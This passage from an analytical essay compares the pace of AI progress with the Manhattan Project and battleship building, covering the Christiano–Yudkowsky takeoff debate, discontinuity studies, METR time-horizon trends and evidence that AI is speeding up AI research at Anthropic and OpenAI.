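A supporter of an AI sprint could fairly object that all six were small. Strategic Computing took less than a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, and even the energy programme peaked at about a quarter of it. Both projects that reached 0.4 per cent of GDP, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, succeeded. But governments commit that much money after seeing evidence that a project can work. Roosevelt did so after British physicists had explained how a bomb could work, and Congress funded Apollo when rockets were already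 putting people into space. Part of the success that people credit to the budgets therefore came from choosing projects that already looked promising. Today's AI spending also followed evidence, because models kept improving, so it is more like the bomb project in 1942 than Strategic Computing in 1983.

Levin and Maas accept that some future sprints will be premature, but argue that even if nine out of ten fail for that reason, the tenth makes the possibility worth preparing for. That is sensible advice for a government worried about being surprised, but on the same numbers a forecaster would give any particular sprint a 10 per cent chance of working.

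### The signs Levin and Maas proposed in 2020

Levin and Maas proposed watching for six signs of a runway. Since then, two have appeared clearly, three partly, and one hardly at all.

Progress now depends heavily on capital. Levin and Maas considered such dependence a good sign because a company can buy more chips but can't reliably buy more discoveries. The behaviour of well-informed people has changed just as much. Levin and Maas suggested that a laboratory that suddenly sought and attracted far more money had probably found ways to use it. In 2020 no laboratory had billions a year. Klein reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company, which has mostly rented its computing, is now developing its own data centres because it can't get enough. Governments have changed less. The US-China Commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI is the kind of signal that Levin and Maas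 had in mind, but the Genesis Mission is not a sprint.

Spending is limited evidence about AGI. Like Levin and Maas, Wachter and Wachter infer what companies expect from how much they invest. They calculate that the spending they project for 2027 makes sense if AI makes its own sector about 2.7 times as productive. That would be a remarkable gain, but well short of a machine that can do every job. The companies could also all be wrong, as investors in new technologies have been before.

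Fast feedback has arrived in programming and mathematics but much less in physical work. Researchers also have part of what Levin and Maas call a production function, a rule that relates resources to results. Scaling laws relate compute quite precisely to prediction error, but not to useful abilities. Levin and Maas also wanted several approaches pursued in parallel, so that one failure would not stop everything. Several companies are building frontier models, but most of them rely on transformers trained in similar ways. Having several companies protects the field if one is badly run, but not if the shared method has a flaw. The Americans protected themselves against that kind of failure by pursuing both uranium and plutonium.

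The first sign Levin and Maas listed, a set of defined sub-problems that would add up to AGI if researchers solved each of them, has hardly appeared. Companies have lists of weaknesses to fix, such as unreliability on long tasks, but nobody can show that fixing them all would be enough, and rivals do not agree on what AGI is. Companies have still spent hundreds of billions of dollars and got much better models, although Levin and Maas expected that large sums could not be spent usefully without such a roadmap. The companies needed to know only the next step, which was usually to train a larger model or train it in a new way. Investors have kept paying because each step produced something to sell.

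## Battleships and atomic bombs: steady improvement or a sudden jump

Navies improved battleships one step at a time, much as AI companies improve their models. Designers started from the previous class, legislators voted the money in public, and several rival countries built similar ships. The Manhattan Project had no earlier bomb to improve on in 1942, and it would produce either a weapon or nothing. People have argued for years about whether AI will develop more like the ships or more like the bomb, but battleships improved less smoothly than that contrast suggests.

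### What HMS Dreadnought changed

Portsmouth Dockyard laid down HMS Dreadnought on 2 October 1905 and sent it out on trials a year and a day later. It joined the fleet in December 1906, 14 months after work began, when a British battleship usually took about three years. The yard saved time by gathering much of the steel in advance and by taking gun turrets being made for two other battleships, Lord Nelson and Agamemnon, which delayed both of those ships. The next British battleships of the new type took a little over two years each.

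The table compares Dreadnought with the two British classes designed just before it. A broadside is everything a ship can fire to one side at once, excluding its smallest guns. Displacement is the ship's weight, here fully loaded.

| | King Edward VII | Lord Nelson | Dreadnought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered service | 1905 | 1908 | 1906 |
| Building time | nearly 3 years | about 3½ years | 14 months |
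| 12-inch guns | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Medium guns | 4 of 9.2-inch, 10 of 6-inch | 10 of 9.2-inch | none |
| Broadside | about 4,700 lb | about 5,300 lb | about 6,800 lb |
| Displacement | about 17,200 tons | about 17,800 tons | about 20,700 tons |
| Top speed | 18.5 knots | 18 knots | 21 knots |
| Cost | about £1.5 million | about £1.65 million | about £1.8 million |

The number of heavy guns jumped from four to ten with Dreadnought, but the ship cost only about 8 per cent more than Lord Nelson and weighed about 16 per cent more. Its broadside was only 28 per cent heavier, because the older ships also fired many medium guns and Dreadnought could aim only eight of its ten heavy guns to one side. Its speed came from steam turbines, which no battleship had used before.

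Size is harder to judge because the trend depends on the years included. The newest British battleships had grown by only about a tenth between 1892 and 1905, so a forecaster in 1905 would have thought Dreadnought, a fifth heavier than King Edward VII, well out of line. But by 1914 Iron Duke weighed nearly 30,000 tons. Steady growth from 1892 to 1914 would give about 23,000 tons for 1906, which makes Dreadnought slightly small for its date. With hindsight, its size marks the point where growth sped up.

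Other countries were not far behind. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti had argued in print for a ship with twelve 12-inch guns in 1903. The US Congress approved two ships with eight such guns in March 1905, and Japan laid down a ship slightly heavier than Dreadnought that May. The American ships entered service in 1910, so if Portsmouth had not built Dreadnought so quickly, the new type would probably have appeared three or four years later.

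### Forty years of bigger ships

Dreadnought made every older battleship second-rate, and Britain had the most of them. Germany had its first ship of the new type in service by October 1909. Brazil could not build one, but it bought one from a British yard and had it by 1910. That was four years after Dreadnought, and nobody could have bought an atomic bomb that soon after Hiroshima.

Budgets were public and half-built ships are hard to hide, so Britain and Germany could each forecast the other's fleet fairly well. But in 1909 British ministers believed that Germany was secretly building faster than its published programme, and after a public outcry they ordered eight ships in one year instead of four. The expected German surge did not come. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (faster ships with similar guns but thinner armour) to Germany's 17.

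The largest battleship guns grew from 12 inches in 1906 to 13.5 in 1912, 15 in 1915, 16 in 1920 and 18.1 on Japan's Yamato in 1941. Yamato weighed about 71,700 tons fully loaded. The biggest battleship doubled in weight roughly every 20 years over this period, even though a treaty stopped most construction for part of it.

None of these figures indicated that battleships were about to become obsolete. In July 1921, bombers led by the American airman Billy Mitchell sank Ostfriesland, a captured German battleship. Naval officers objected that the ship had been at anchor with no crew to fight back or pump out water, and the argument went on for another twenty years. In November 1940, 21 British biplanes put three Italian battleships out of action in harbour at Taranto. In December 1941, Japanese aircraft sank the British battleship Prince of Wales and the battlecruiser Repulse at sea, with their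 crews fighting back. American carrier aircraft sank Yamato in April 1945.

The US Navy retired its last battleship in 1992. Angelo (2026), in *A $20B battleship the U.S. abandoned after WWII is back*, reports that President Trump now wants 20 to 25 new ones, and that analysts at the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, expect each to cost at least $20 billion and to be an easy target for modern missiles. A trend can therefore stay smooth to the end and still mislead if people no longer need what it measures.

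The United States built four Iowa-class battleships, its last class, for about $100 million each in wartime dollars. The $2 billion spent on the bomb could have bought about twenty. Iowa took two years and eight months from keel to commissioning, almost exactly the time from Groves's appointment to Trinity. Unlike Groves at his appointment, though, the navy knew what it would get when it laid Iowa's keel in June 1940.

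Hardly anyone has compared AI's pace with that of battleship building. People who write about arms races mention the Anglo-German rivalry for its politics. But the comparison rests on the idea that important technologies improve steadily because many builders keep refining something that already works, and that idea has a well-known defender.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on which past to expect

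Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky on a blog. Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, as earlier inventions had. In his view, each of those inventions had made the next possible. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, took a similar position in 2018.

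Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that poor versions of something are easier to build than good ones, so they come first. The second is that a somewhat poor AGI would matter almost as much as a good one. If both are true, AI will transform the world before anybody builds full AGI. He gave this "slow takeoff" a testable definition, in which the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. That is growth of about 19 per cent a year, which is slow only compared with a faster takeoff.

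He thought the argument had a great record for past technologies, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. They break the second premise, because a lump of uranium below the critical mass doesn't work as even a weak bomb. Christiano said he would be fairly persuaded by reasons to expect a jump in AI that were as strong as the reasons to expect one from the bomb.

In September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question in writing, joined by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. They began with the board game Go. Christiano said that programs had improved by about one "stone", a unit of playing strength, each year from 1980 to 2015. He estimated that DeepMind's AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, then gained about 16 years' worth of improvement in five. Allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, he first put it seven to nine years ahead of the earlier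 trend, then settled on ten. He attributed the jump to how little effort people had put into Go before DeepMind spent heavily on it, and he did not expect a similar jump in a field where companies were already investing heavily.

Yudkowsky distrusted the unit because, he said, somebody with enough hindsight can usually find a measure that makes a surprise look predictable. Christiano answered that his Go graph dated from 2014, before the surprise.

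They then discussed which past technologies AI resembles. Christiano named early computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, rockets, cars, trains, factories, solar panels and genome sequencing, and said that Yudkowsky instead expected AI to be like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers' Flyer was as good a comparison for his view as the bomb. He was thinking of AGI as an invention, while Christiano was thinking of the average performance of an industry. World output changes smoothly because it is the sum of a vast number of small things, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the same of one new machine. He said that somebody with 95 per cent of the technology for a self-copying artificial organism would not get even 10 per cent of the effect.

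Christiano accepted that inventions and industries behave differently, but he thought this supported his view. The Flyer was a leap that hardly mattered at the time, and few people had been working on flight because the first successes were worth so little. Aeroplanes had to become much better before they changed anything, and by then they were an industry with many builders and fairly steady progress. He thought AI had already been through the early stage, with impressive prototypes around 2012, and was now scaling up in an increasingly predictable way.

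Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano would dismiss the bomb as well, since it arguably did not change who won the war, and plotting destruction against the whole cost of the industry might make even nuclear weapons look like business as usual. Christiano partly agreed. He said the bomb was more sudden than almost anything else, but it had taken years and tens of billions of today's dollars. With a few more years and a few more tens of billions, it would have been a large but not absurd improvement in destruction per dollar. He regarded it as the outer limit of what was plausible, and still far less abrupt than what Yudkowsky expected.

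Yudkowsky said GPT-3 had few uses because it was not quite right and not quite complete, like a car that drives itself well in only 99 per cent of situations and is therefore nearly worthless. He added that regulators and customers would keep imperfect AI out of most of the economy, so AGI might arrive in a world that had barely changed. Christiano thought GPT-3 had few uses mainly because it was still stupid. He said chip design, software and manufacturing would readily adopt imperfect AI, whatever happened in housing and health care.

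Their remaining disagreement was about AI that improves AI. Both accepted that a system able to transform itself in two hours would come after one that needed two years. Christiano thought years would separate the two systems. He expected AI's abilities to double about once a year while people did the work, then in six months and then three after AI took over. Yudkowsky suspected there was a threshold, like the one our ancestors crossed, below which self-improvement achieves little and above which it is fast. Christiano complained that this gave him nothing to bet on in the meantime. Yudkowsky replied that he expected the future to be hard to predict, and that saying so was not the same as making a bold forecast.

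A reader pointed out that a perfectly smooth process can still change character. Let *Q* be the quality of AI, let people improve it at a steady rate *a*, and let AI add improvements in proportion to its own quality:

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = a + rQ$$

While *rQ* is small, *Q* rises in nearly a straight line. Once *rQ* is much larger than *a*, *Q* grows exponentially. There is no sudden jump, but a straight line drawn through the early points would badly underestimate later progress. When *rQ* = *a*, the two terms are equal and progress is twice as fast as people alone could make it. Christiano said that he already used models of this kind, usually with a steeper second term.

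### Counting the jumps

Meanwhile, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and prospects of AI, had been checking how common jumps are. By 2020 it had examined 37 technological trends, such as the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the temperature at which materials lose their electrical resistance. For each trend, the researchers fitted a line or an exponential curve to the earlier records and calculated how many years early a new record came. If engineers opened a bridge in 1931 that set a record the old trend would not have reached until 1960, it would count as a discontinuity of 29 years.

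They found ten events that clearly equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge and the Great Eastern, a British passenger ship of 1858 that was several times larger than any before it. The Great Eastern lost money, and nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years. People had suggested many of the 37 trends because they suspected a jump, so the rate of jumps among ordinary technologies is probably lower.

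Nuclear weapons are among the ten. The Nagasaki bomb released about 4,500 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, while the best chemical explosives released less than twice as much. AI Impacts estimated that this jump equaled roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, which supports what both men had said about cost. Ord's figure of $97 million for a uranium bomb comes to about $6,500 per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with at most a few hundred dollars for a ton of TNT. The gain in damage falls between the gains in energy by weight and in power per dollar. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated after the war that about 210 ordinary bombers could have done the damage that one did at Hiroshima.

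Measured in years of earlier progress, a small jump in a slow trend can count for more than a large jump in a fast one. British battleships grew slowly before 1905, so Dreadnought's extra weight amounts to more than twenty years of progress, though the ship was only a fifth heavier. For heavy guns, the method gives no finite answer because the earlier trend was flat. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows more than 100,000-fold in ten years, so an AI system on such a trend could be a thousand times better than expected and still fall short of a ten-year jump.

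Two of the trends came from AI. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs had no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. The neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest did not make a jump that large in error rate either, although it changed what a whole field worked on.

### Time horizons

The most closely watched trend in AI since then comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on software tasks that lasted from seconds to many hours and then gave the same tasks to AI models. They fitted a curve for each model, which in simplified form is

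$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do every job that takes a person two hours, or that it can work alone for that long. The people were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so an employee who knew the project would be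 quicker.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the old rate, the 50 minutes of March 2025 would have grown to about six hours by then, and models would have reached 27 hours about 15 months later than they did. The comparison is approximate because the tasks have changed since the first study. By AI Impacts' method, the 15-month gap is a discontinuity of a little over a year.

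The speed-up also came in stages. Greenblatt (2025), a safety researcher, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The latest figure is about 110 days. He had thought companies might reach eight hours by August 2025 by spending far more on training models through trial and error. They did spend far more, but he saw no very large jump. Christiano's view predicts this sort of record. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016, after AlphaGo, that the next warning sign might be a similar sudden leap in programming. Programming ability has improved enormously, but through successive doublings.

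The comparison is not quite fair to Yudkowsky, because he too expects progress to look fairly gradual until AI crosses a threshold. Smooth progress so far is much stronger evidence against his reading of AlphaGo than against his forecast of what happens after that threshold.

### How much depends on the measure

As with Dreadnought, whether progress looks steady or sudden depends on how it is measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A small improvement in a model within this range could appear on the chart as a sudden jump.

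*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) uses a different correction, which allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. If that applies to the newest figure of 27 hours, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that has not been checked.

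Measurements of work inside the companies give a much lower figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. That implies a horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's best result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from these figures, and similar ones from Google, that forecasters have mistaken tidy test tasks for real work, and that the gap between performance on the two is growing. His evidence of growth covers only a few months, but the current size of the gap is hard to dispute, and it matters for anyone who reads METR's "27 hours" as three days of an employee's work.

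Success also varies a good deal with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the software that serves models to users. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, which, like designing tests, is work that a computer can't check.

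### A step or a steeper slope

Dreadnought's size looked like a single jump in 1906, but a decade later it looked like the start of faster growth. AI researchers had the same difficulty telling the two apart in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored far above its predecessors. If Mythos was a single jump, progress should have returned to its old rate afterwards.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers the best evidence, though Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth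 in compute did not cause the speed-up, and guessed that AI use in research accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The unreleased models that METR saw rule that out, because they continue the steeper line. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws METR's chart with different trend lines, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. There are too few points to tell whether there was a jump as well as a steeper slope, but every version that fits includes a steeper slope. Something similar happened in 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Epoch AI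 found that improvement on several measures of AI ability sped up at about that time, and warned that the gain may be smaller where answers are hard to check. Both times a new kind of model made later progress faster, a pattern that differs from both the single leap of 1945 and the even pace people usually mean by steady improvement.

METR's figures can be put into the equation proposed by the reader in the 2021 exchange. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then *rQ* is about 0.8 of *a*, and AI's own contribution is close to overtaking the old human rate. METR's wider range puts *rQ* anywhere from about a quarter of *a* to 1.6 times *a*, so the crossover may be some way off or already past. The calculation also requires separating AI's contribution from the researchers', which can't be done cleanly because, Anthropic's staff told METR, AI mostly assists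 researchers and seldom works alone.

### The two men's forecasts in late 2026

Christiano was right that imperfect AI would be valuable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Yet OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. On Yudkowsky's account of the nearly complete car, systems that fall short of an employee should have been close to worthless.

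He was less accurate about speed. Soon after the 2021 exchange he said that larger networks and known techniques would bring steady gains over the next five years in areas such as proving theorems and automating research, but that the results would be crude and below human level. Those five years have passed, and AI has proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. "Crude" is a better description of its research, at least for designing useful tests. He also guessed that there was about a 10 per cent chance that a system would by now be clearly on course to improve itself, though slowly and with the judgement of a dim child.

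Christiano's present forecast is far more alarming. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The magazine notes that few people share that timetable, even among those who worry about such risks. Kokotajlo, who made the argument from flight, now runs the AI Futures Project. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that he and his colleagues expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. One of them, Eli Lifland, had expected this in about 2030 before METR's report.

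These forecasts are compatible with a smooth curve, since a smooth curve can be very steep, but they fit badly with Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. That definition requires the economy to double over four years, growing about 19 per cent a year, before it explodes. No large economy is growing nearly that fast, and if AI took over its own development in 2027 and the economy then exploded, there would be no time for the four-year doubling. In 2021 Christiano also expected chips, software and the research behind them to make up 10 to 20 per cent of GDP by the time AI took over its own improvement. American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells is about 2.5 per cent of GDP, and adding software and salaries would not bring it near 20. Either AI will take over its own improvement later than the November forecasts imply, or the change will be more abrupt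 than he thought in 2021.

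## Where comparison with past projects misleads about AI

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked at the same history, and each found inventions that supported his view. Critics of historical comparison think this is bound to happen, because history is long enough to contain a precedent for nearly anything. Historians of the Manhattan Project object that people who invoke it misunderstand what it was. Two other objections are that nobody agrees on what would count as finishing AI, and that AI now does some of the research that improves it.

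### Reference class tennis

In his 2008 argument with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson took an outside view based on the whole of human history. On his figures, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunters, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years once industry took over. The shifts to farming and industry multiplied the growth rate by about 250 and about 60. A third change of that size would have the economy doubling every few weeks or months. Hanson expected the gains to spread widely, as they had before, rather than go to one project that ran ahead of everyone else.

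Yudkowsky answered that farming and industry had little in common with a machine that redesigns itself, even though all three could be plotted on one graph. He accepted base rates for software projects, because new projects tend to run late for the same reasons as old ones. When the causes are different, he thought, a forecaster has to reason from those causes and should expect only rough answers.

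People on the forum LessWrong came to call it "reference class tennis" when each side of an argument picks the past comparison that suits its conclusion. One person cites the Wright brothers, who proved experts wrong, and the other cites flying cars, which were predicted but never became common, so neither can win. In a 2010 essay, Yudkowsky complained that people were using the outside view, which means predicting from similar past cases, to end arguments that they should have continued.

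In Davidson's calculation, the chance of AGI by 2036 ranges from about half a per cent to 12 per cent depending on the reference class, so a forecaster who wanted a low or high estimate could choose a class that gave it.

Defenders of the outside view can reply that reasoning from causes has the same weakness, but that it is harder to see. People also choose the mechanism they favour, and often think their own case is special, as Kahneman's curriculum team did. A forecaster who uses a base rate has to name the reference class, so critics can challenge it. A careful forecaster can also choose several classes before working out what each implies, and publish all the results, which is roughly what Davidson did.

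Still, the mechanism is clearly the better guide in some cases, including the bomb. By the 1930s physicists had a theory connecting mass to energy, and had measured atomic masses well enough to calculate that splitting a uranium nucleus would turn about a thousandth of its mass into energy. That is about fifty million times the energy a carbon atom gives off when it burns. Nobody could have predicted this from the slow improvement of ordinary explosives. AI researchers have no comparable theory connecting compute to abilities, so they can only partly follow the advice to study the mechanism.

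In 2021 Kokotajlo proposed that people drop the term "outside view" and name the method they were actually using. His fellow forecasters had applied the term to counting similar cases, extending a trend line, deferring to experts, averaging several models and distrusting whatever sounds strange. They had even applied it to a forecast of AI from the computing power of the brain, which is about as detailed a model as anyone had built. The good evidence for the outside view, such as Flyvbjerg's on railways, concerns only counting similar cases, and Kokotajlo thought the other methods had gained credibility from it that they hadn't earned. His rule doesn't tell forecasters which class of cases to choose, but it would have forced Chris Wright to admit that his figure of two and a half years rested on a single analogy.

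### What the historians object to

Wellerstein searched Google's collection of scanned books and found that Americans seldom wrote of "a Manhattan Project for" something during the Cold War. The phrase became much more common after the Soviet Union fell, when fewer readers remembered the original project. He points out that nobody could have called publicly for the first one, because its security staff would have silenced them. He also objects to the popular picture of the project as a triumph of pure science, since the factory sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford took about 80 per cent of the money.

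In Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar argued that physicists had worked out the essentials of the theory of the atomic bomb by the summer of 1942. The work after that was mostly engineering and chemistry, much of it done by companies such as DuPont. He was writing about a plan to map the brain, which he thought was more like the small-scale nuclear physics of the 1930s, when scientists did very good work in ordinary laboratories without military leadership.

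This objection is now somewhat weaker for AI. Most AI spending now goes on chips, buildings and electricity, so an industrial bomb project is a closer match for AI in 2026 than a purely scientific project would be. The objection still holds in part, because the bomb project was secret, had one customer and did not have to earn its money back.

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, a 2019 essay by the historian Martin and the philosopher of science Halina, gives the fullest list of differences. Seven years later, some of its five points have held up much better than others.

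Martin and Halina began by saying that physicists had done the hard science before the Manhattan Project started, whereas AI researchers still lacked the principles of intelligence. The claim about physics is a little too strong, because Fermi's reactor had not yet run when Groves took over, and a new nuclear measurement ruled out the plutonium gun in 1944. The claim about AI is still largely true. Martin and Halina inferred that crash funding for a field without settled principles would be a much riskier investment, but companies have since made that investment and got far more capable models. Aeroplane builders also got a long way without a full theory.

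The second point, which has held up best, was that the bomb was a complicated but clear problem and AGI is not. The third was that the flight of refugees from Hitler had brought an unusually large share of the world's physicists to one country, where they worked toward one goal because of the war. AI researchers are still divided among rival companies, which wastes effort but also means that one badly run laboratory can't ruin the whole field.

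The fourth point, about money, is out of date because Martin and Halina were thinking of governments, and the money came from companies. They put the bomb's cost at $30 billion in modern money, and noted that DARPA had promised $2 billion for AI over five years. They thought such large sums almost impossible to raise in peacetime, because Congress had cancelled a giant particle accelerator in 1993 when its cost reached $12 billion.

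Their last point was that the Manhattan Project's scientists worked in fear of a Nazi bomb, and that worries about AI were not as great. Many people in the field are now badly frightened, but their fear has not always made them want to hurry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on all the leading companies to slow down. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The physicists of 1942 had a reason to hurry because they feared a rival's bomb, whereas Amodei fears the technology itself, including his own company's. A forecaster therefore can't assume that greater fear will lead to faster progress.

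Martin and Halina accepted only one similarity between the Manhattan Project and AI, that building the technology is only part of success. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists wrote the Franck Report, which foresaw an arms race and urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon, but the government did not follow it. Martin and Halina expected AI's makers to have as little say, so the similarity concerns control of the technology more than the pace of progress.

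They proposed the electrical grid as a better comparison. Private companies began it piecemeal, and it spread gradually, with pervasive but diffuse effects. So far that describes AI's effect on the economy quite well. Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* argues that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, which makes it all the more puzzling that growth and jobs have changed so little. But the grid is a guide to how fast people adopt a technology, and it gives no reason to think that the models themselves will improve slowly.

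### No agreed finishing line

The Manhattan Project's scientists knew within seconds of the Trinity detonation that they had succeeded, and Moderna's scientists knew on the day they counted the cases in their vaccine trial. But definitions of AGI differ so much that two people can predict it for the same date and mean different events, or predict it for dates twenty years apart and expect the same future.

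*Obsolete*, a 2026 book about the AI industry, argues in the extract *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the term has been abused past the point of usefulness. It instead considers when a machine will produce labour, meaning that it could join a team indefinitely, do a job from end to end and make employees superfluous. It compares today's models to consultants whom a company can hire only once. Each can read what earlier consultants left behind and do a limited amount of work before a new one has to take over. By this standard, a system that does 99.9 per cent of a job may still be far from producing labour, because somebody has to be there for the rest.

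Readers of Astral Codex Ten were just as divided in early 2026. Some thought language models were already AGI, since anyone shown them twenty years earlier would have said so. They thought people had quietly raised the standard to "at least human level" because the real thing was less exciting than they had hoped. Another reader thought AI would never be "as smart as humans" in any useful sense, because it is already far better at some things and far worse at others, and there may be no moment when the two balance. If that is right, it is a mistake to ask how many years away human-level AI is, although one could ask that about the atomic bomb.

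The usual reply is that forecasters can predict something checkable instead of AGI. Navies never finished improving the battleship, but an analyst in 1910 could still forecast its tonnage. OpenAI has tried this with its own research. In autumn 2025 it announced a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had met the goal.

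That example also shows the problem with the reply. Two months later, the company estimated that its agents completed 35 per cent of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intern who finished a third of those tasks unaided would not usually count as able to do jobs of several days. The two statements are compatible if "can carry out" means "sometimes carries out", which the definition allows. To be checkable, a goal needs a success rate and an outside judge as well as a date.

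### AI that helps to build AI

AI companies use each model to help develop its successors, whereas a half-finished bomb could not help the scientists at Los Alamos design the rest of it, and a battleship could not help engineers design the next one. If this speeds up the work greatly, the length of any past project is a poor guide to how long AI development will take, because people did all the thinking in those projects and the speed of their thinking hardly changed.

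The best evidence that it makes a difference is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which found models improving at about twice their earlier pace. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that this estimate depends heavily on the analysis. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and is 1.4 if other companies' models are included.

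METR noted that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. It saw no serious obstacle to further acceleration over the following 12 months. But according to Infobae, its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment, and it had little confidence in that conclusion.

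Anthropic's employees thought the effect was far larger. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals need not make a faster company. Amdahl's formula can reconcile the two figures. Suppose that AI makes people 12 times as fast at a share *f* of the work and does nothing for the rest. The company then speeds up by 1.9 if

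$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/12} = 1.9$$

which gives an *f* of about 52 per cent. If AI did that half of the work instantly, the company would still be only 2.1 times as fast as before. If AI instead spread to 80 per cent of the work at the same 12-fold speed, the company would be 3.75 times as fast. The polls could be wildly inflated without changing this much, since a fivefold gain in place of 12 puts *f* at 59 per cent. On these assumptions, future speed depends far more on how many kinds of research AI can do than on how quickly it does the ones it has already taken over.

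In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded at 69 per cent of communication tasks and 58 per cent of analysis, but at 43 per cent of work on research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They launched training runs successfully 35 per cent of the time. Their success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent, but as the company warned, this partly reflects which tasks researchers chose to hand over. Success rates can rise because people have learned which tasks not to give an agent, even if the agent itself has not improved.

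Most of the ideas still come from people. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with every main idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, and said the models helped carry them out. This had begun to change by GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that some researchers working on the first stage of training developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

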